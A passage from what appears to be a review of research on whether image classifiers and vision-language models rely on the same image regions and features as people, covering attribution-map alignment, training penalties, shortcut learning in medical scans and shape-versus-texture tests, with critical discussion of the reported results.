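*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) keeps the network design fixed and varies what the network learns to do. Discriminative training teaches it to predict the class of an image, and generative training teaches it which images are probable. The study uses joint energy-based models, in which the logits z give the class probabilities through the softmax function, as usual, and also the relative probability of the image:

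p(image) ∝ Σ_j exp(z_j)

The researchers trained 11 versions on ImageNet, varying the weight α on the generative goal from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They scored the maps against ClickMe with the same normalised rank correlation as the 2022 study. Feature alignment was highest at α = 0.3. The maps were diffuse and fragmented at α = 0, but concentrated more on the regions people had painted at α = 0.3.

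Differences in network design can't explain this result, so it is good evidence that the training goal can affect a feature alignment score. It is weaker evidence that the classifier's answers depend on different pixels. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't affect the class probabilities, but it changes the probability the model assigns to the image. Generative training therefore constrains this amount, while discriminative training leaves it arbitrary. This may improve the gradient maps, as in Srinivas and Fleuret's experiments, without changing which pixels the answer depends on.

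The way the study computes its maps adds to this concern. Based on the definition in its appendix, the maps appear to use the gradient of the image's probability, which combines all the classes, so they may show what makes a picture typical of photographs in general. At α = 0, the network hasn't been trained on that probability, so a poor map is unsurprising. At α = 1, the network hasn't learned to classify at all. Maps based on differences between class logits would show more clearly whether the evidence for the network's answer had changed.

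The network also works on a compressed version of each photograph, and the researchers use the decompression program to carry the gradients back to the pixels, so its scores are not directly comparable with those from 2022. The study cites a finding by Wolff and colleagues that blurring an ordinary classifier's input can reproduce part of generative models' apparent advantage in matching people. Some of that advantage may therefore come from ignoring fine detail, which doesn't require a model of the image.

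### Attention in vision-language models

*Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines models that write captions. The researchers trained four small models by pairing each of two image encoders, which process the photograph, with each of two text decoders, which write the words. The encoders were a convolutional network and a vision transformer, and the decoders were a transformer and an older design called an LSTM. The researchers also tested two much larger models, Molmo 7B-D and Qwen3.5 9B, which had not been trained for the experiment's tasks.

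Eye trackers recorded 49 people looking at 200 photographs while 22 of them described the whole scene and the other 27 said what a person in the picture was paying attention to. The table gives each model's rank correlation with individual people's gaze maps, as a share of the average correlation between two people's maps. The corrected columns remove the part that an average gaze map of the other photographs explains.

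| | Describing the scene | Corrected for the centre | Describing a person's attention | Corrected for the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional encoder, LSTM | 89% | 54% | 89% | 68% |
| Convolutional encoder, transformer | 61% | 48% | 74% | 54% |
| Transformer encoder, LSTM | 83% | 63% | 81% | 66% |
| Transformer encoder, transformer | 48% | 36% | 57% | 52% |
| Molmo 7B-D | 94% | 89% | 86% | 78% |
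| Qwen3.5 9B | 66% | 32% | 76% | 54% |

These percentages are much higher than DenseNet121's 38% largely because they are measured against a lower ceiling. The best small model's correlation with the gaze of people describing scenes was 0.22, slightly below DenseNet121's correlation of about 0.25 with the ClickMe maps. The gaze ceiling compares two individuals, whereas the ClickMe ceiling compares averages from two groups of players.

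Before the correction, the small model with a convolutional encoder and an LSTM (about 63 million parameters) does about as well as Molmo (about 7 billion). After the correction, Molmo is clearly ahead. Qwen3.5 is also large but falls to 32% on the first task, below all four small models. These results don't support a simple rule that alignment rises or falls with size, and two large models are too few to establish a trend.

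The best small model's attention was also almost uniform. The effective number of image patches it covered was about 195 of the 196 available, compared with 26 for people describing a scene. A rank correlation can still be high because it ignores the size of the differences between patches. Blurring the maps raised every small model's score, by 3.5 to 14.4 percentage points. The models' order didn't change when the researchers chose the best amount of blur for each. The increase supports the idea that smoothing contributed to the higher figure in the 2025 ClickMe comparison.

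These scores use attention weights, which don't measure how much each patch influences the caption. For the models with transformer decoders and the two large models, the researchers selected the single attention head that best matched people's gaze, from 784 heads in Molmo and 128 in Qwen3.5. They tested the selected head on other photographs, so chance adds little to the scores. The experiment therefore shows that these models contain some human-like attention, but the heads that match people well may have little effect on what the models write.

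### When errors become more human-like

Output alignment, by contrast, may increase with accuracy. Linsley and colleagues cite several studies in which networks' decisions became more like people's as accuracy improved, and say that even the patterns of errors grew more similar. One of these studies, by Dehghani and colleagues, examined a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters. These results are compatible with a decline in feature alignment, since two observers can make similar errors while using different evidence.

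The improvement may not continue once models surpass people. In Athreya and Malladi's silhouette test, most of the models that surpassed people fell short of the human level of error consistency. Error consistency may rise while models are catching up with people and fall after they overtake them, which would reconcile these findings. Comparing studies can't settle this, because they use different images and differences in accuracy also affect kappa.

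Within the family of 11 networks in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, the network with the most human-like errors was different from the one that best matched the ClickMe maps. Error consistency with people on distorted images was highest when α was about 0.5 to 0.6, while the match with ClickMe was highest at 0.3. The large image generators Imagen and Stable Diffusion had higher error consistency than any of the 11, probably helped by broader training data and text.

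## Can a classifier be trained to rely on the features people use, and does it help?

Ordinary training doesn't reliably produce attribution maps that match human ones, but developers can make the match part of the training goal. They usually add a term to the classification loss that penalizes influence from pixels outside the region people marked. Such training can change the maps a great deal, but it is harder to show that the classifier's answers then depend on different evidence, or that any improvement came from the human information.

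### Penalising influence in the wrong place

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use a mask A that equals 1 wherever pixel d of image n should be irrelevant and 0 elsewhere. Their loss has three terms:

loss = −Σ_n Σ_k y_nk log p_nk + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log p_nk)² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²

The first term is the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which is low when the correct class gets a high probability (y_nk is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others). The second term adds up the squared gradients at the pixels marked irrelevant. The third, weight decay, keeps the network's parameters θ small. Ross and colleagues usually set λ₁ to 1,000, which made the first two terms similar in size.

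The penalty uses the sum of the log probabilities over the classes. With two classes, the gradient of this sum is (1 − 2p) times the gradient of the difference between the logits, where p is the probability of one class. The sum's gradient therefore stays large for confident predictions, where the gradient of the probability itself is close to zero, but it is zero when the classes are equally probable.

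Ross and colleagues shrink the gradients at irrelevant pixels but do not constrain those at relevant pixels, because even a relevant pixel should have a small gradient when the image is far from the boundary between classes. *CAMAL* (2026) lowers the influence of irrelevant pixels and also raises that of relevant ones. It measures the influence α inside the mask of relevant pixels and β outside it, usually with Grad-CAM, and minimises β − α.

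Ross and colleagues tested their penalty on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square encoded the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Without the penalty, the network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images. The same network reached 96% in testing on ordinary digits. Penalising the gradients on the squares overcame the problem.

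In another experiment, they made tiny coloured images that a network could classify by either of two rules, one about the four corners and one about the top row. The network learned the corner rule every time. When they penalised reliance on the corners, it learned the other rule, and 50 annotated images (0.2% of the data) were enough if every training step included some of them. This is good evidence that a penalty can change which pixels a network uses, at least when there are two clear alternatives. But Ross and colleagues point out that penalising the gradients at all pixels can also improve performance on new images, so better accuracy doesn't prove that the mask was in the right place.

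### The neural harmonizer

Fel and colleagues developed a method, the neural harmonizer, that compares the pattern of a network's gradient map g with a ClickMe map φ:

loss = λ₁ Σ_i ‖z(P_i(g))⁺ − z(P_i(φ))⁺‖ + cross-entropy + λ₂ Σ_j θ_j²

P_i produces several versions of the map, each smaller and blurrier than the last. Players' clicks are not precise to the pixel, and the coarser versions let the network learn the right region without reproducing every click. The function z subtracts the map's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so multiplying all the gradients by 10 has no effect on the loss. The plus sign means negative values become 0, which limits the comparison to pixels with above-average importance. The other two terms are the same as in Ross and colleagues' loss.

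For example, suppose a human map of four pixels is (0, 0, 1, 3) and the network's map is (2, 0, 0, 6). After standardising and removing negative values, both become (0, 0, 0, 1.63), so the loss at this scale is zero. The loss therefore doesn't penalise the first pixel's weak influence on the network, even though no player clicked there.

Fel and colleagues trained four networks this way on ImageNet. For photographs without a ClickMe map, they used only the cross-entropy and weight decay. A vision transformer's feature alignment rose from 28.7% to 72.6% of the noise ceiling, and its accuracy improved by 4%. VGG16 and ResNet-50 showed similar improvements, while EfficientNetB0 gained alignment but almost no accuracy. The networks also matched the Clicktionary maps better, although they hadn't been trained on them.

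The higher alignment shows that the networks learned to produce human-like gradients for new photographs, but little more, because the training minimised nearly the same difference that the score measures. The gain in accuracy is more surprising, but part of it may come from other training choices. Fel and colleagues checked that VGG16 and ResNet-50 matched their published accuracy when trained with the same settings and no harmonizer, but they report no such check for the transformer.

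Harmonization barely changed a different kind of map, attention rollout. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning human and machine vision*, a supplement to the main study, report that rollout had a correlation of 0.393 with the ClickMe maps for the ordinary transformer and 0.38 for the harmonized one. They suggest that the harmonizer changes how the transformer combines information and not where it attends. The result would also fit a change mostly in the gradients, and rollout can't distinguish between these explanations because it ignores the chosen class.

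Their experiment with masked images is better evidence. They showed people and networks images of animals and vehicles in which only the pixels rated most important in Clicktionary were visible, and scrambled noise replaced the rest. As more pixels became visible, the harmonized transformer's accuracy rose in a more human-like way than the ordinary transformer's, although its training had not included this task. The harmonized transformer probably learned to make better use of the parts people select. But a network can recognise a dog from its face and still be misled by snow in the background. The experiment didn't test for this, since noise replaced the background.

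### Masks from a network or a language model

Collecting human masks is expensive, so some recent methods generate them. In ALIGN, which Hong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, introduced, a second network called the masker produces a mask M with values between 0 and 1. The masker learns to maximise the difference between the correct class's probability in the highlighted part of the image and in the rest:

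difference = p_y(x ⊙ M) − p_y(x ⊙ (1 − M))

If the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 from the highlighted part and 0.2 from the rest, the difference is 0.7. Two further terms keep the mask small and smooth. Training alternates between improving the masker and improving the classifier, whose Grad-CAM map has to match the mask.

ALIGN uses no human information except the class labels. If the classifier recognises boats by the water, the masker may highlight the water, and the next step will reinforce the shortcut. The mask's shape can also reveal the class. *Information-Bottleneck Approach to Salient Region Discovery* (2019) shows this with a system that classifies masked images, each containing a digit and four added rectangles. The learned masks often selected rectangles and avoided the digit, yet accuracy was about 99%. When the researchers uncovered additional patches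 at random, accuracy fell to about 33% for some digits. ALIGN's classifier trains on complete images, so it has less opportunity to learn to read the class from the mask's shape, but the masker can still exploit how the classifier responds to unnatural shapes.

Hong and colleagues tested ALIGN with ResNet-18 on eight sets of photographs. It was more accurate than ordinary training on six of them. Across all eight, the difference ranged from a gain of 5.7 percentage points to a loss of 3.9. They also tested 12 pairs of collections, training on one and testing on the other. ALIGN did best of five methods on eight pairs and worse than ordinary training on the other four. The average gain over ordinary training was 1.3 points.

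Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, bring human knowledge back in with a short written description of each class. Their method has four steps:

1. Select the training images on which the classifier is most confident, since shortcuts tend to produce confident answers.
2. Compute a map with a version of SHAP and group the positive influence into clusters by position.
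3. Give a vision-language model the image, the clusters and the class description, and have it judge whether each cluster covers something relevant.
4. Fine-tune the classifier with Ross and colleagues' loss, penalising gradients in the rejected clusters.

Koebler and colleagues tested this on knee X-rays. In the training images, half of the healthy knees had a hospital tag, but only 2.5% of the arthritic ones did. In the test images, tags were equally common in both classes. They divided the images into four groups, by diagnosis and by whether there was a tag. With GPT-4o as the critic, accuracy in the group where the classifier did worst rose by 16 percentage points, and overall accuracy did not fall. Because tags did not predict the diagnosis in the test images, this gain is better evidence than a change in the maps would be that the classifier relied less on tags.

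The method requires someone who can describe which features matter. For skin lesions, the vision-language model could reject every cluster away from the lesion. For knees, it wasn't used to judge which part of the joint was relevant, so it rejected only the tag.

### Penalising a change that reverses the answer

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Causal Alignment for Reliable Disease Diagnosis*, replace the gradient with a counterfactual, a nearby image x* that the classifier would assign to another class y*:

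x* = argmin over x′ of [cross-entropy(f(x′), y*) + α × distance(x′, x)]

Then they penalise any part of the change that lies outside the radiologists' mask m, which is 1 in the marked region:

penalty = ‖(x* − x) ⊙ (1 − m)‖₁

The classifier gets a high penalty if the easiest way to change its prediction from "malignant" to "benign" is to alter a symbol in the corner. Training with this penalty takes a lot of computation because x* changes with the network. Liu and colleagues use the implicit function theorem to estimate how x* would change without differentiating through every step of the search.

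They tested the method on lung and breast scans, after adding a plus sign to the malignant training images and a minus sign to the benign ones. In the test images, the signs were random.

| Training | Accuracy: lung | Accuracy: breast | Map inside the mask: lung | Map inside the mask: breast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment penalty | 53.5% | 59.2% | 5.7% | 14.3% |
| Gradient penalty | 65.6% | 55.9% | 3.4% | 8.4% |
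| Counterfactual penalty | 70.1% | 63.3% | 58.7% | 62.1% |
| Counterfactual penalty and described attributes | 72.2% | 65.6% | 75.1% | 80.5% |
| Only the marked region as input | 78.9% | 72.6% | 100% | 100% |

The attributes in the fourth row are radiologists' descriptions, such as whether a mass has an irregular edge. The maps come from Grad-CAM, which the penalty doesn't act on directly, and the random signs provide a separate test of the shortcut. Together, the two results are good evidence that the networks came to rely less on the signs.

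The comparison with the gradient penalty is less reliable. On lung scans, the gradient penalty scored 65.6% and another method in the study scored 34.3%, and neither score varied between runs. The two scores add up to 99.9%, as they would if one network labelled every scan benign and the other labelled every scan malignant. If so, the gradient penalty may have failed here because of poor training settings, and the result is weak evidence about gradient penalties in general.

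### Training attention to follow gaze

*Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* fine-tunes only the attention weights of a vision transformer, about a third of its parameters. One term in the training loss brings attention rollout closer to human maps from Salicon, which were made from mouse movements, and a second keeps the class token's final representation close to the original. After tuning, the rollout maps matched the human maps better on all five measures. The original transformer attended slightly more to large objects than to small ones, while the tuned one attended more to small objects, as people do. Accuracy stayed practically the same on ordinary, distorted and unusual photographs.

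The paper presents this as alignment "at no cost", but accuracy did not improve either. That is not surprising, because the training penalised changes to the class token, on which the answer depends. For feature alignment, this is a weakness, because the loss in effect rewards a new map while doing little to make the network use different evidence.

A similar procedure on ResNet-50 lowered its accuracy from 80.3% to 68.7% and made its maps less human-like. The paper attributes the difference to the transformer's separate attention mechanism. But the ResNet-50 experiment also used Grad-CAM, updated a different part of the network and gave the map a much smaller weight in the loss, so it can't isolate the effect of the architecture.

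### Do the gains depend on correct masks?

Repeating the training with wrong masks can test whether human information helps. *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) did this for a model that answers questions about pictures. Two earlier methods had improved the model by training it to rely on regions that people considered important. The researchers reversed the importance scores so that the model learned to rely on irrelevant regions, and its accuracy was within 0.3% of the original result. The improvement therefore didn't require the right regions, and may have come from a general effect of the penalty. Similarly, Baniecki and colleagues' X-ray classifiers had almost the same accuracy whether they were trained towards or away from the outlines.

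Hong and colleagues replaced ALIGN's masks with outlines from SAM, a general program for separating an image into objects, or with the brightness of each pixel. The table gives each version's accuracy in per cent.

| Photographs | No guidance | SAM outlines | Brightness | ALIGN's masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC2007 | 85.61 | 85.51 | 86.90 | 86.91 |
| LabelMe | 80.31 | 77.66 | 78.79 | 80.23 |
| Caltech101 | 99.95 | 99.80 | 99.86 | 99.98 |
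| SUN09 | 81.76 | 79.70 | 80.13 | 82.54 |
| Location 38 | 77.37 | 80.02 | 78.04 | 83.62 |
| Location 43 | 74.89 | 72.02 | 70.09 | 72.47 |
| Location 46 | 73.95 | 73.06 | 75.92 | 77.27 |
| Location 100 | 88.39 | 89.13 | 89.45 | 90.54 |

Hong and colleagues conclude that even SAM and brightness masks improve on no guidance. For accuracy, the table doesn't support this. Brightness did better than no guidance on four of the eight sets, and SAM on only two. Brightness also beat SAM on six, though it contains no information about where an object is. ALIGN's own masks did better than brightness every time, so the choice of mask does matter, but they come from the classifier's responses and not from people. (The figures for no guidance are identical to those for an earlier method, DRE, whose regularisation ALIGN adapts, so they may come from the same runs.)

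Koebler and colleagues instead varied the model used as the critic. With GPT-4o, 87% of the rejected clusters on the knee X-rays contained part of a tag, and accuracy in the worst group rose by 16 points. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, only 42% did, but accuracy rose by 9 points. The correct verdicts could explain this smaller gain, or penalising gradients almost anywhere may help somewhat. With GPT-5, every rejected cluster contained part of a tag and accuracy rose by 20 points, which suggests that accurate masks help. Rejecting clusters at random would show how much of the gain doesn't depend on the critic's judgement.

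*Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* includes a control of this kind, another transformer trained on the same human maps but shuffled between photographs. The correctly trained version matched people better, so the match did depend on pairing each photograph with its own map. However, attention to people and animals also increased in the shuffled version relative to the original model, by about half as much as in the correctly trained version.

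### Differences between patient groups

Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interplay of Human-AI Alignment, Fairness, and Performance Trade-offs*, asked whether training a chest X-ray classifier on regions marked by radiologists makes it fairer to patients of different ages and sexes. They trained a vision transformer on X-rays from several collections, with an extra loss for the overlap between its attention and the marked regions. Accuracy and related measures improved when they tested it on other collections. They also calculated the gap between the patient groups for each of three findings.

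Luo and colleagues report improvements in 27 of 30 comparisons, but six of the 30 measure the match with the radiologists' regions, not fairness. Of the 24 fairness gaps in their results, 18 became smaller. They consider the gap in AUC the most relevant because positive and negative cases are so unevenly represented. That gap shrank in three of six comparisons. For lung nodules, the gap in accuracy between age groups grew from 16.1 to 20.1 points, although this test set had only 247 X-rays. The results are encouraging for edema and mixed for the other two findings.

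Random regions also narrowed the gaps between the sexes, but they lowered performance. Luo and colleagues suggest that random regions weaken the link between the predictions and patients' characteristics. A gap can also narrow because accuracy falls more in the better-served group. If accuracy falls from 90% to 82% in one group and from 80% to 78% in the other, the gap shrinks from 10 points to 4, though both groups are worse off. Reports of a smaller gap should therefore give the accuracy of each group. Fairness improved as the share of training data with human regions rose to 75%, then worsened at 100%.

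### How a map can change while the evidence stays the same

A gradient penalty acts only on the slope at the training images. In the digit experiment, the shade of the grey square takes just ten values, which one can number s = 0 to 9. Consider a network that includes this function:

h(s) = s − sin(2πs) / 2π

The slope of h(s) is 1 − cos(2πs), which is zero at every whole number, so the penalty at the training images would also be zero. But h(s) equals s at every whole number, so the network could still identify the digit from the shade. Ross and colleagues' network evidently didn't learn such a function, since its accuracy recovered when the shades were random.

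*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) shows that this is a general weakness. In a two-dimensional example, a gradient penalty made the classifier insensitive to an irrelevant feature at every training point, but the boundary between the classes still depended on that feature elsewhere. The paper proves, for a simpler type of model, that the penalty gives robustness only if the model is smooth enough. Making it that smooth may lower its accuracy.

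Other maps have loopholes too. A cell in a network's last convolutional layer can contain information from a large part of the image, so a network could move information about a clue in the corner to a cell over the object, and Grad-CAM would then highlight the object instead of the corner. Srinivas and Fleuret showed that logit maps can also change while the probabilities stay the same.

Conversely, a classifier can generalize well even when its saliency maps highlight a misleading feature. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, trained networks to tell whether an image contained one cross or two. In the training images, the position of a box in a bottom corner indicated the answer, but this rule was reversed in the test images. Networks trained in the ordinary way had a test AUC of 0, so they relied entirely on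 the box. Another version was trained on images in which the pixels around the crosses were shuffled, so none contained an intact box. It did well on the test images, but its maps still highlighted the box, possibly because nothing in its training had taught it to ignore one.

On these artificial images, the networks whose maps matched the masks better usually did better in testing. In two tasks with real medical images, where a disease was associated with a particular hospital or camera angle, several forms of training with masks improved performance on new data, but networks whose maps matched the experts' regions better didn't reliably perform better. Viviano and colleagues suggest that some causes of failure have no particular location in the image. That fits the pneumonia study, in which the hospital could be identified from most regions of an X-ray, so penalizing influence outside the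 lungs probably wouldn't have removed every clue.

Tests that don't use the trained map can show whether the evidence has changed:

| Test | If only the map changed | If the evidence changed |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the background with one from another class | The answer changes as often as before | The answer changes less often |
| Use images in which the shortcut is random or reversed | Accuracy drops as much as before | Accuracy drops less |
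| Hide the region people marked | The score falls about as much as before | The score falls more |

A shuffled-mask control, with the same penalty strength, is needed as well to show that the human information caused the change.

### Remedies that need no maps

Changing the training data is a more direct way to stop a classifier from using a shortcut. In the pneumonia study, networks did best on X-rays from Indiana when the disease was equally common at both training hospitals. Balancing the data this way required knowing where each image came from, but no masks or maps.

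Koebler and colleagues compared their method with three such remedies. Subsampling discards images until every combination of class and shortcut is equally common. Deep Feature Reweighting retrains only the last layer on a small balanced set, in the hope that the network has already learned the right features but gives them too little weight. Just Train Twice trains a network briefly, finds the images the network has difficulty with, then trains a second network using those images more often.

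On the knee X-rays, subsampling raised accuracy in the worst group more than the vision-language critic did, but it greatly lowered overall accuracy, probably because it left too little data. In a similar test on skin lesions, where coloured bandages were the shortcut, only 10 of the 1,800 malignant images showed a bandage, so reducing all four groups to that size leaves 40 of 3,600 images. Just Train Twice helped slightly but inconsistently on the skin images, and Deep Feature Reweighting didn't help on either dataset. The developers of the competing method ran the comparison, and both datasets have very few counterexamples, which puts balancing at a particular disadvantage.

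When there are no counterexamples at all, as in the digit experiment, balancing is impossible. Someone then has to collect new images, edit the existing ones or mark what is relevant. A mask can also be useful without an attribution map. Viviano and colleagues' ActDiff compares the network's internal features o for the original image and for a copy with the pixels outside the mask shuffled:

loss = cross-entropy + λ‖o(x with shuffled background) − o(x)‖₂

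This method penalises the network directly for responding to the background. On the artificial images, the network learned the task with this method, whereas training with gradient penalties was unstable and never reached the best performance. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* similarly trains networks to keep their outputs stable when irrelevant pixels change, though it finds this harder when there are many such pixels.

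Replacing backgrounds doesn't always work. One method in Liu and colleagues' comparison added edited images to the training data, some with the relevant region changed and some with the surroundings changed. It reached only about 50% accuracy on both the lung and the breast scans. A network trained on edited images learns to ignore only what the edits vary, and the edits can introduce artefacts that become new shortcuts.

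## Does the right place in the image mean the right feature?

An attribution map shows which pixels influenced the classifier, but not which property of those pixels mattered. If a map highlights an apple, the classifier may have used the apple's shape, its stalk, the gloss of its skin or only its redness. All of these are in the same place, so the map can perfectly match the region a person would mark even if the classifier would call a red ball an apple and miss a green apple. To identify the property, researchers have to change one property while keeping the others fixed, or trace the properties inside the network.

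### The cat with an elephant's skin

Most of this research concerns shape and texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. One of its images has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and none of its top three answers was a cat. A map that highlighted the animal would have fitted either answer, so it would not have shown whether the network relied on shape or texture.

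The full test uses 1,200 such images from 16 classes. It counts the answers that name the class of the shape (n_s) and those that name the class of the texture (n_t), and ignores the rest:

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) reports a shape bias of 96% for people and 22% for ResNet-50. The same network design learned to use shape when Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues trained it on repainted photographs, so the design alone doesn't cause the preference for texture.

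Later studies found several faults in the test. The ratio doesn't show how well a network recognises either property. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network that gets 8% of its answers right by shape and 2% by texture scores the same as one that gets 80% and 20%. They also asked people to identify the shapes and textures in the images. Agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures, so people find many of the textures hard to recognise. The repainting also covers the background, so texture takes up more of the image than shape. In the original experiment, people answered by clicking on silhouettes of the classes, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

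Shape bias can change while the network stays the same. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred the test images given to a large CLIP model. Its shape bias rose steadily from 0.60 as blur removed more of the fine texture. Error consistency with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37 at the best blur setting. People had seen the pictures for only 200 milliseconds, and the human eye picks up little fine detail in so short a time. Part of the gap between people and networks may therefore come from differences in the detail available to them rather than in the features they tend to use.

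### Removing one property at a time

A network that chooses texture when texture and shape conflict doesn't necessarily need texture to classify an ordinary photograph. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) therefore weakened one property at a time instead of setting them in conflict. They cut photographs into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt the overall shape, or into a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to grey. Twenty people and 12 networks classified 800 photographs. The table shows how much of their original accuracy remained.

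| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

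ResNet-50 lost almost three quarters of its accuracy when the pieces of the 6 × 6 grid were shuffled. Each piece is about 37 pixels wide and keeps its texture, so a network that used only texture should have lost little accuracy. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture.

The comparison between columns is weaker than it looks because the changes were not equally strong. By Burgert and colleagues' own measures, shuffling into a 6 × 6 grid left about 18% of the shape information, while a nearly identical smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture. A stronger filter might have hurt the networks more. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, which may confuse a network as black patches do. Comparing people with networks within the same column is safer. In these comparisons, ResNet-50 with basic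 training depended more than people did on every property, including texture, while CLIP came within about three percentage points of people in every column.

Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 on medical and satellite images. Removing colour substantially reduced accuracy on most of the medical datasets. The satellite classifiers depended on texture more than the others did, as one might expect for classes such as fields and residential areas. Shape is therefore not the right standard for every task. Dermatologists use colour too, but the researchers tested people only on everyday objects, so their results don't show whether the medical classifiers used colour as experts do.

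Kim and colleagues instead show shape and texture in separate images. They score each by the average of 1/r, where r is the rank of the correct class among all of the network's predictions. On this test, ResNet-50 shows almost no preference for texture (0.49, where 0.5 is neutral), compared with 0.77 on the conflicting images. However, the shape images show objects such as clocks and the texture images show different ones such as strawberries, so the scores measure what a network can recognise, not which property it would use when one object has both.

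### The same pieces in a different order

In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) built pairs of pictures, with both pictures in a pair made from the same 16 square pieces. In one pair, the pieces form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. A network scores a point only if it recognises both pictures. With nine possible classes, guessing would succeed on about 1.2% of the pairs (1/9 × 1/9).

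A vision transformer trained on labelled photographs recognised both animals or objects in 23.6% of the pairs, while a SigLIP model of the same size did so in 77.8%. Their accuracy on ImageNet was almost the same (76.4% and 75.0%). The two networks could have similar attribution maps and still differ greatly in how they use the arrangement of parts.

Doshi and colleagues also found that adversarial training, which had raised shape bias in the older test, had little or no effect on the anagram score. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 that best matched the ClickMe maps in 2025 may therefore have gradients in the right places without making better use of overall shape.

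### Shape and texture in vision-language models

Gavrikov and colleagues tested vision-language models on the conflicting images and found a shape bias of 53% to 74% when the models chose from a list of classes. This is far above ResNet-50 and well below people. Rewording the question moved one model's shape bias between 49% and 72%. A single score therefore can't describe which features such a model uses, because the user's question is part of the input. The tested models, such as GPT-4V, are now old, and the study used the original conflicting images with their faults. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that adding language to the training of image encoders also shifted them from texture towards shape, again on conflicting images.

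Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Would you still call this Dax?*, avoided familiar classes by giving made-up names to objects, many of which were also invented. People and five models saw an object and an altered version, and rated whether the two could share a name. Both groups gave lower ratings after a change of shape than after a change of texture. The models gave higher ratings overall and accepted some versions that people rejected. The ratings show that shape matters to the models' judgments when they compare two pictures, which is a different task from naming one.

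Results on silhouettes are less favourable. Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora (2026), in *BareBones*, tested 26 models on white shapes against black and report a universal collapse without colour and texture, but their results include exceptions. On 1,160 Pokémon characters, GPT-4.1 fell from 79.0% to 49.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 78.2% to 23.0%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 barely changed (27.6% to 27.4%). On a set of thin objects, the average for 16 open models fell by only one point.

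A silhouette also lacks the eyes, folded limbs and other edges inside the outline, so a fall in accuracy doesn't show that a model had relied on texture. Baranwal and colleagues add that the low resolution of their images, at most 200 pixels across, may have caused some of the errors. But in Athreya and Malladi's test, most models named silhouettes more accurately than people did. Much of the difference between the two results may be because telling a few everyday objects apart by their outlines is much easier than naming one character among 1,160.

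### How people and networks use the parts they see

Two observers can rely on the same region of an image but extract different information from it. Fel and colleagues call the question of which region observers rely on "where" and the question of how they use it "how", and they designed an experiment to test "how". They took 100 photographs of animals and 100 of other things from Clicktionary. They revealed between 1% and 100% of the important pixels in each image, placed them in the centre, and filled the rest with scrambled noise.

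The 199 participants saw each image for 400 milliseconds and had 550 milliseconds from when it appeared to press a button for "animal" or "not animal". Each person saw only one version of each photograph, so nobody could remember a fuller version. The networks chose among their usual 1,000 classes, and the researchers checked whether the most probable class was an animal.

People in a hurry make mistakes even when the whole image is visible, so Fel and colleagues normalised the accuracies and compared how quickly they rose as more pixels appeared. For example, if people reached 90% at best and 72% with a tenth of the pixels, the second figure would count as 0.8 (72/90).

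An ordinary vision transformer needed more of the important pixels than people did to reach the same normalised accuracy. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to match the human curve less well, as with the maps. BagNet33 matched it most closely.

BagNet33's top result is surprising because the model ignores how parts are arranged, which people recognise easily. The result suggests that the curve measures how much visible material an observer needs, and that different ways of using this material can produce similar curves. Fur or an eye may also be enough to detect an animal without any overall shape, and the noise may introduce missingness bias. The experiment is therefore good evidence that many networks handle these fragments differently from people, but weak evidence about which features the networks use.

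### Maps for individual concepts

Concept relevance propagation is meant to show what a classifier used as well as where. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *From attribution maps to human-understandable explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*. The method runs ordinary relevance propagation from the class score down to a chosen layer, keeps the relevance of one channel, sets the others to zero and continues to the pixels. Repeating this for each channel produces separate maps. Researchers then name each channel by looking at the images in which it had the most relevance.

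Suppose the score for "apple" is 10, and three channels of a layer share it:

| Channel, as named by the researcher | Relevance | Where its map lies |
|---|---|---|
| Red surfaces | 7 | Skin of the apple |
| Round outlines | 2 | Edge of the apple |
| Stalks | 1 | Top of the apple |

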